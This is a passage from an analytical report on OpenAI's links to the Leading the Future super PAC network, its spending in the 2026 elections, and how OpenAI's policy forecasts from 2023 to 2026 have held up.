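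The evidence most awkward for OpenAI came from Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, which is part of the network. On 3 May 2026 he texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with Vlasto and Moffatt, not him. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, replied that no part of the network had ever received OpenAI money and that Vlasto and Moffatt alone make its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

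These accounts are consistent if Leamer meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI". Leamer explained that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly. If so, his texts are weak evidence that the company donated, but they do suggest that at least one senior person in the network saw little difference between Brockman's money and OpenAI's, and thought it bought some influence.

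### The race against Alex Bores

The network's biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. By White's tally, Think Big spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all the network spent opposing candidates that year.

Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much. Most of their money came through Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and relies heavily on funding from Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts Public First's spending on Bores at about $15 million. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) puts the total from all the groups that favour safeguards at more than $19 million. Most of the difference came from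 two super PACs. Dream NYC, whose donors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, spent $2.48 million. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $1.9 million by early June, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*.

Published totals for the race run from under $10 million to over $40 million because they cover different groups and dates:

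| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $9.67 million | AI super PACs on both sides, up to 4 June | Transformer |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First only | Sledge |
| About $27 million | AI groups on both sides | Fearn |
| More than $40 million | All outside groups | Sataua |

The $27 million that Fearn calls "outside spending" is the total the AI groups spent for and against Bores. Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, about $2 million less than Sataua's figure. Even on the lower figure, Bores's side outspent Leading the Future by two to one.

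Anthropic's share is hard to determine. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that, like Build American AI, need not disclose its donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. But Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, the super PAC that backed Bores, and the filings do not show which donors that money came from.

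Some OpenAI employees also gave money to support Bores, while OpenAI's president was paying to defeat him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave Dream NYC $200,000. By 4 June, people who worked at OpenAI had made 21 contributions directly to Bores's campaign, worth $57,500, compared with $186,000 from Anthropic employees.

Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but it hardly gained a friendlier congressman, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

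### New endorsements and anonymous accounts

In 2025, Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws. By June 2026, Transformer reported, they were endorsing some of those laws. Build American AI backed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act despite spending millions against Bores.

The timing is some evidence of OpenAI's influence, especially since the network's largest donor, Andreessen Horowitz, favored the opposite position. Another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, had opposed both bills. But the network gave up little by endorsing them, since SB 315 had already passed when Build American AI supported it and the RAISE Act was already law. The network also kept backing candidates opposed to strict regulation.

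Leading the Future's methods also embarrassed OpenAI. In its 1 June statement, OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning campaigns that pose as grassroots opinion. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts on X. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, had exposed the accounts. Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. She reported that the agency behind it said it answered directly to Vlasto. None of this reporting shows that OpenAI knew about the accounts or the influencers.

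The network's spending is also hard to trace. Sledge found that Think Big and American Mission sent most of their money through new Delaware companies, which hid the advertisers and consultants who ultimately received it. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, alleged in May that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future says its practices are legal, and the Federal Election Commission lacks the quorum to act on the complaint.

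### Staff pressure and the second $25 million

The 1 June statement followed the tense May meeting at which employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC. Some employees were relieved by the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and added that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF". But by mid-July seven current employees, including Wolfe, had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. Cerón Uribe, who gave $200,000 of that, told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

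By then Brockman had decided to stop giving. Leading the Future had announced that he and his wife would donate $50 million in all, and in February it told The New York Times to expect the second half by the end of March, but the money never came. In June Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company, and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the Times obtained the message and published it at the end of September. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the decision, which fits Brockman's explanation.

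Brockman's retreat matters less than it might have because he made it privately. Leading the Future follows Fairshake's model, which works partly by frightening politicians, and for more than three months they had no public sign that one of the group's two main backers had stopped paying. Brockman has not publicly asked for his first $25 million back or disowned the campaigns it paid for. In a May interview, he went only as far as saying he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

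### The autumn campaign and the results

In October, Reuters compared the network's spending with OpenAI's new requests for federal safety rules. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) found that the network was spending millions across at least 48 congressional races to elect opponents of AI restrictions. Brockman had signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits companies to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

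Rozen's examples are a little milder than her summary. Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky, wanted federal law to block state AI rules, which OpenAI also wants once a federal framework exists. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state opposed "heavy-handed" regulation, a position compatible with many kinds of regulation. Hunt said the group was looking for champions of a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". But if the network wanted the compulsory tests and audits OpenAI was requesting, it could have made support for them a condition of its help, and Rozen reports no sign that it did.

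By then it was also avoiding close races. Sledge analysed election records and independent race ratings and found that AI super PACs as a whole had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs.

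Among candidates in competitive November races, the network spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, with $5.2 million over the whole cycle by White's latest tally. She lost by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Two Republican House candidates whom American Mission had backed also lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include OpenAI staff, had campaigned against both. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Think Big supported with about $260,000, held his seat by five points, so Gage's conclusion in *The AI factions* (2026) that Leading the Future lost every competitive race it entered is slightly too harsh.

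The network can still report a high win rate because it spent mostly on safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which a group spends small sums on near-certain winners to earn their loyalty and improve its record. The network's losses don't clearly show how much influence it has either, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and most of the Republicans whom Public First supported also lost.

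Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028.

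## Which of OpenAI's policy predictions held up?

OpenAI has usually argued for or against rules by predicting their effects. A legislator who believed in 2024 that a safety bill would drive engineers out of California had a good reason to vote against it, whatever OpenAI's motives were. But OpenAI's arguments were weak if its predictions were poor.

OpenAI's arguments between 2023 and 2026 contained nine forecasts that can be judged separately. By December 2026, one had partly come true, and OpenAI had abandoned one outright and another in part. The other six are untested, often because no government adopted the rule OpenAI had warned about. A forecast counts as borne out if the predicted event happened, failed if its conditions arose but the event did not follow, untested if the conditions never arose or there is still time left, and abandoned if OpenAI dropped it.

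### Superintelligence and an international inspector

The earliest forecast is in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever published on 22 May 2023. They thought it "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations.

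A claim that something is conceivable can hardly be wrong, so a fairer test is whether AI reaches that level by May 2033. It has moved quickly in that direction. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), when the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is still less than half, and freelance projects leave out a lot of expert work, but if progress continues at a similar rate, ten years will look like a cautious estimate.

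They also predicted that "we are likely to eventually need something like" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. They expected companies to adopt parts of the new agency's future rules voluntarily before individual countries imposed them. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make enforcement practical.

The first stage has at least partly happened, since OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. But no international body can inspect frontier developers or restrict what they release. This doesn't refute the forecast, because OpenAI gave no date and predicted only that the world would need such a body, not that governments would create one.

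OpenAI now asks for less international oversight than it once did. Its June 2026 agenda lists international governance bodies among the "more ambitious ideas" that policymakers should begin considering, but these bodies would coordinate rather than inspect. In September Lehane wrote that OpenAI was "increasingly convinced that compatible international standards will be necessary", but countries could agree on standards without letting anyone inspect their laboratories.

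### Leaving the European Union

Two days after the superintelligence post, Altman spoke to reporters at University College London about the EU's draft AI Act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He worried that the draft might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk". But he also said OpenAI would try to comply and that the law was "not inherently flawed", so the remark was milder than the headlines suggested.

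Altman withdrew his threat to pull OpenAI out of Europe the same week he made it. On 26 May 2023 he wrote that the company had "no plans to leave", which DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called a U-turn. In 2025 OpenAI signed the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and it says it was the first American company to do so.

OpenAI might have struggled to comply with the draft Altman was criticising, even though it later signed the code. Legislators changed that draft after he spoke, and the code covers the separate duties they wrote for general-purpose models. But he dropped the warning before any of those changes, so the prediction counts as abandoned.

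### Engineers leaving California

Saunders and Kokotajlo, the former employees who answered OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, cited the European episode as a reason to doubt the similar warning in that letter. In the letter, dated 21 August 2024, Kwon told Wiener that the bill would hold back innovation and cause "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He did not qualify this prediction with "conceivable", the word OpenAI had used in its superintelligence forecast. OpenAI also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

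Kwon's prediction that the bill would drive entrepreneurs out of California can't be tested because Newsom vetoed it, but there was reason to doubt it at the time. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) describes the bill as requiring extra checks for models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have exempted most of the entrepreneurs Kwon expected to leave.

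The closest thing to a test of OpenAI's predictions about SB 1047 is SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, so it can't show how they would have reacted to SB 1047's strictest parts, which would have required them to take reasonable care against catastrophe and be able to shut a model down.

Kwon argued against state regulation of frontier models rather than the bill's particular precautions. SB 53 is a better substitute for testing that argument because it is also a state law on catastrophic risk from those models. If state regulation itself drove companies away, SB 53 should have had some of that effect. But OpenAI stayed in San Francisco and released GPT-6 Astra about eight months after the law took effect. It also asked California to make the law tougher, which it would be unlikely to do if it were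 losing engineers because of SB 53.

This is only mild evidence against the forecast, because the law is less than a year old and huge investment in AI could hide a small loss of people or projects. Lehane attributed OpenAI's change of mind on some bills to a jump in capabilities, but he did not say whether the company had overestimated the harm from state rules in 2024.

### Losing the lead to China

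In March 2025 OpenAI gave the White House two warnings about China. Lehane wrote that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements that may hinder our economic competitiveness". He argued that this would benefit China because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The other, much stronger warning was that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unlimited access to data and American companies lose "fair use", the copyright doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

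That August, OpenAI (2025) repeated the first warning with an analogy to the Space Race, asking readers to imagine California's aerospace industry "tangled in state-by-state regulations". It counted about 1,000 bills in state legislatures, up from 781 in March.

The United States has kept its lead so far, but the lead is still "not wide", as Lehane described it in 2025, when he also said it was narrowing. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its top three places. Chinese models are some months behind, but they are stronger among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Amazon's new open-weight model on two coding tests.

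State laws may still have shortened the US lead over China, but that lead also depends on chips, investment and researchers, which state AI laws barely affect. China's progress doesn't show that the laws did harm, because DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed OpenAI before California, New York or Illinois had a frontier safety law in force.

The patchwork of state AI laws has also turned out smaller than one would expect from the number of bills, because most bills never become law and legislatures later narrow some that do. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The state replaced the law after the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued, but before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),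 a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

OpenAI itself has partly abandoned this forecast. In September 2026 Lehane urged states to keep legislating while Congress had not acted, to "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". He still wants their laws to match, in keeping with the earlier warning about conflicting rules, but he no longer treats state legislation as helping China.

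The copyright warning is untested because American developers did not lose fair use in the first major rulings on language models, which two federal judges in San Francisco issued in June 2025. William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta* but warned that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts, so these two did not settle the question. The Anthropic settlement does show that a company can pay a very large copyright bill and remain a leading developer.

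### Government approval before release

On 8 May 2025, Altman warned that a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like the EU's would be "disastrous". If the United States required government approval, the test of his forecast would be whether its companies kept their lead or fell behind because of the requirement.

The federal government has not required such approval. The closest equivalent is the voluntary review that Astra went through, which President Trump set up by executive order in 2026. The review caused no obvious disaster, but it provides little evidence about a system in which officials could refuse approval.

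OpenAI's 2026 requests for mandatory testing do not directly contradict Altman, because a law can make a company submit its model to CAISI or an outside assessor without making it wait for permission to release. The difference between required testing and required approval shrinks if a bad result stops the release. Lehane wants countries to agree on when developers should slow down or halt, even if capabilities then advance more slowly. A government that enforced such a limit before release would, in practice, be requiring prior approval.

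OpenAI has abandoned the condition Altman attached to regulation at the same hearing, that it should not slow companies down. Lehane says this is because AI has begun to speed up AI research, which "demands more than voluntary commitments". He now calls strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for adoption and "not a concession against innovation". That is close to the opposite of the 2025 argument, though the forecast about approval remains untested.

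### States first, then Congress

The most recent forecast is reverse federalism. Lehane wrote on 9 September 2026 that as states adopt common safeguards, they "can create a de facto national baseline that Congress can ultimately codify". This is partly a hope, and its first half was already partly true, since California, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws by then. A real test is whether other states do the same.

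OpenAI's predictions have had mixed results. Massachusetts is considering frontier AI legislation with independent audits, which OpenAI supports. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after a letter from the Trump administration, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found a consensus forming but called it "imperfect". States still disagreed on definitions and scope, which have often delayed legislation.

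Congress came closest to OpenAI's idea on 4 June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed outside bodies to check their compliance twice a year. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

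Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. That is close to what Lehane means by codifying them, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected instead to an "aggressive auditing regime". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

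Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Trahan and other co-sponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reporting. Its preemption clause would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

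Congress has not passed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. Some House Democrats wanted to postpone the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

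They may also start with a different bill. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones standing. OpenAI would then get a national baseline but not the uniformity it wants, because states could still go further on the same risks. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, similarly thinks the midterm results could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

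The executive branch has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue over these laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

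None of these measures is a statute, and Lehane told the White House in 2025 that preemption would require an act of Congress. They also work against reverse federalism, which depends on states continuing to pass laws. The Utah bill suggests that the pressure can work even without legal force.

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could exceed experts in most fields within ten years | May 2023 | Fast progress; deadline in 2033 | Untested, but on course |
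| The world will need an international inspection body | May 2023 | No such body; OpenAI now stresses compatible standards | Untested |
| OpenAI will leave the EU if it cannot comply | May 2023 | Altman backed down in two days; OpenAI later signed the EU code | Abandoned |
| SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers away | August 2024 | Bill vetoed; OpenAI stayed and backed the narrower SB 53 | Untested |
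| Differing state laws could help China catch up | March 2025 | US still ahead; effect of state laws unknown; OpenAI supports several | Partly abandoned, otherwise untested |
| Losing fair use would end the race with China | March 2025 | First major rulings on language models favoured developers on training | Untested |
| Heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous | May 2025 | No approval requirement in the US | Untested |
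| State frontier laws will converge | 2026 | Three similar laws; disputes over definitions and scope | Partly borne out |
| Congress will codify them | 2026 | FRONTIER Act not passed | Untested |
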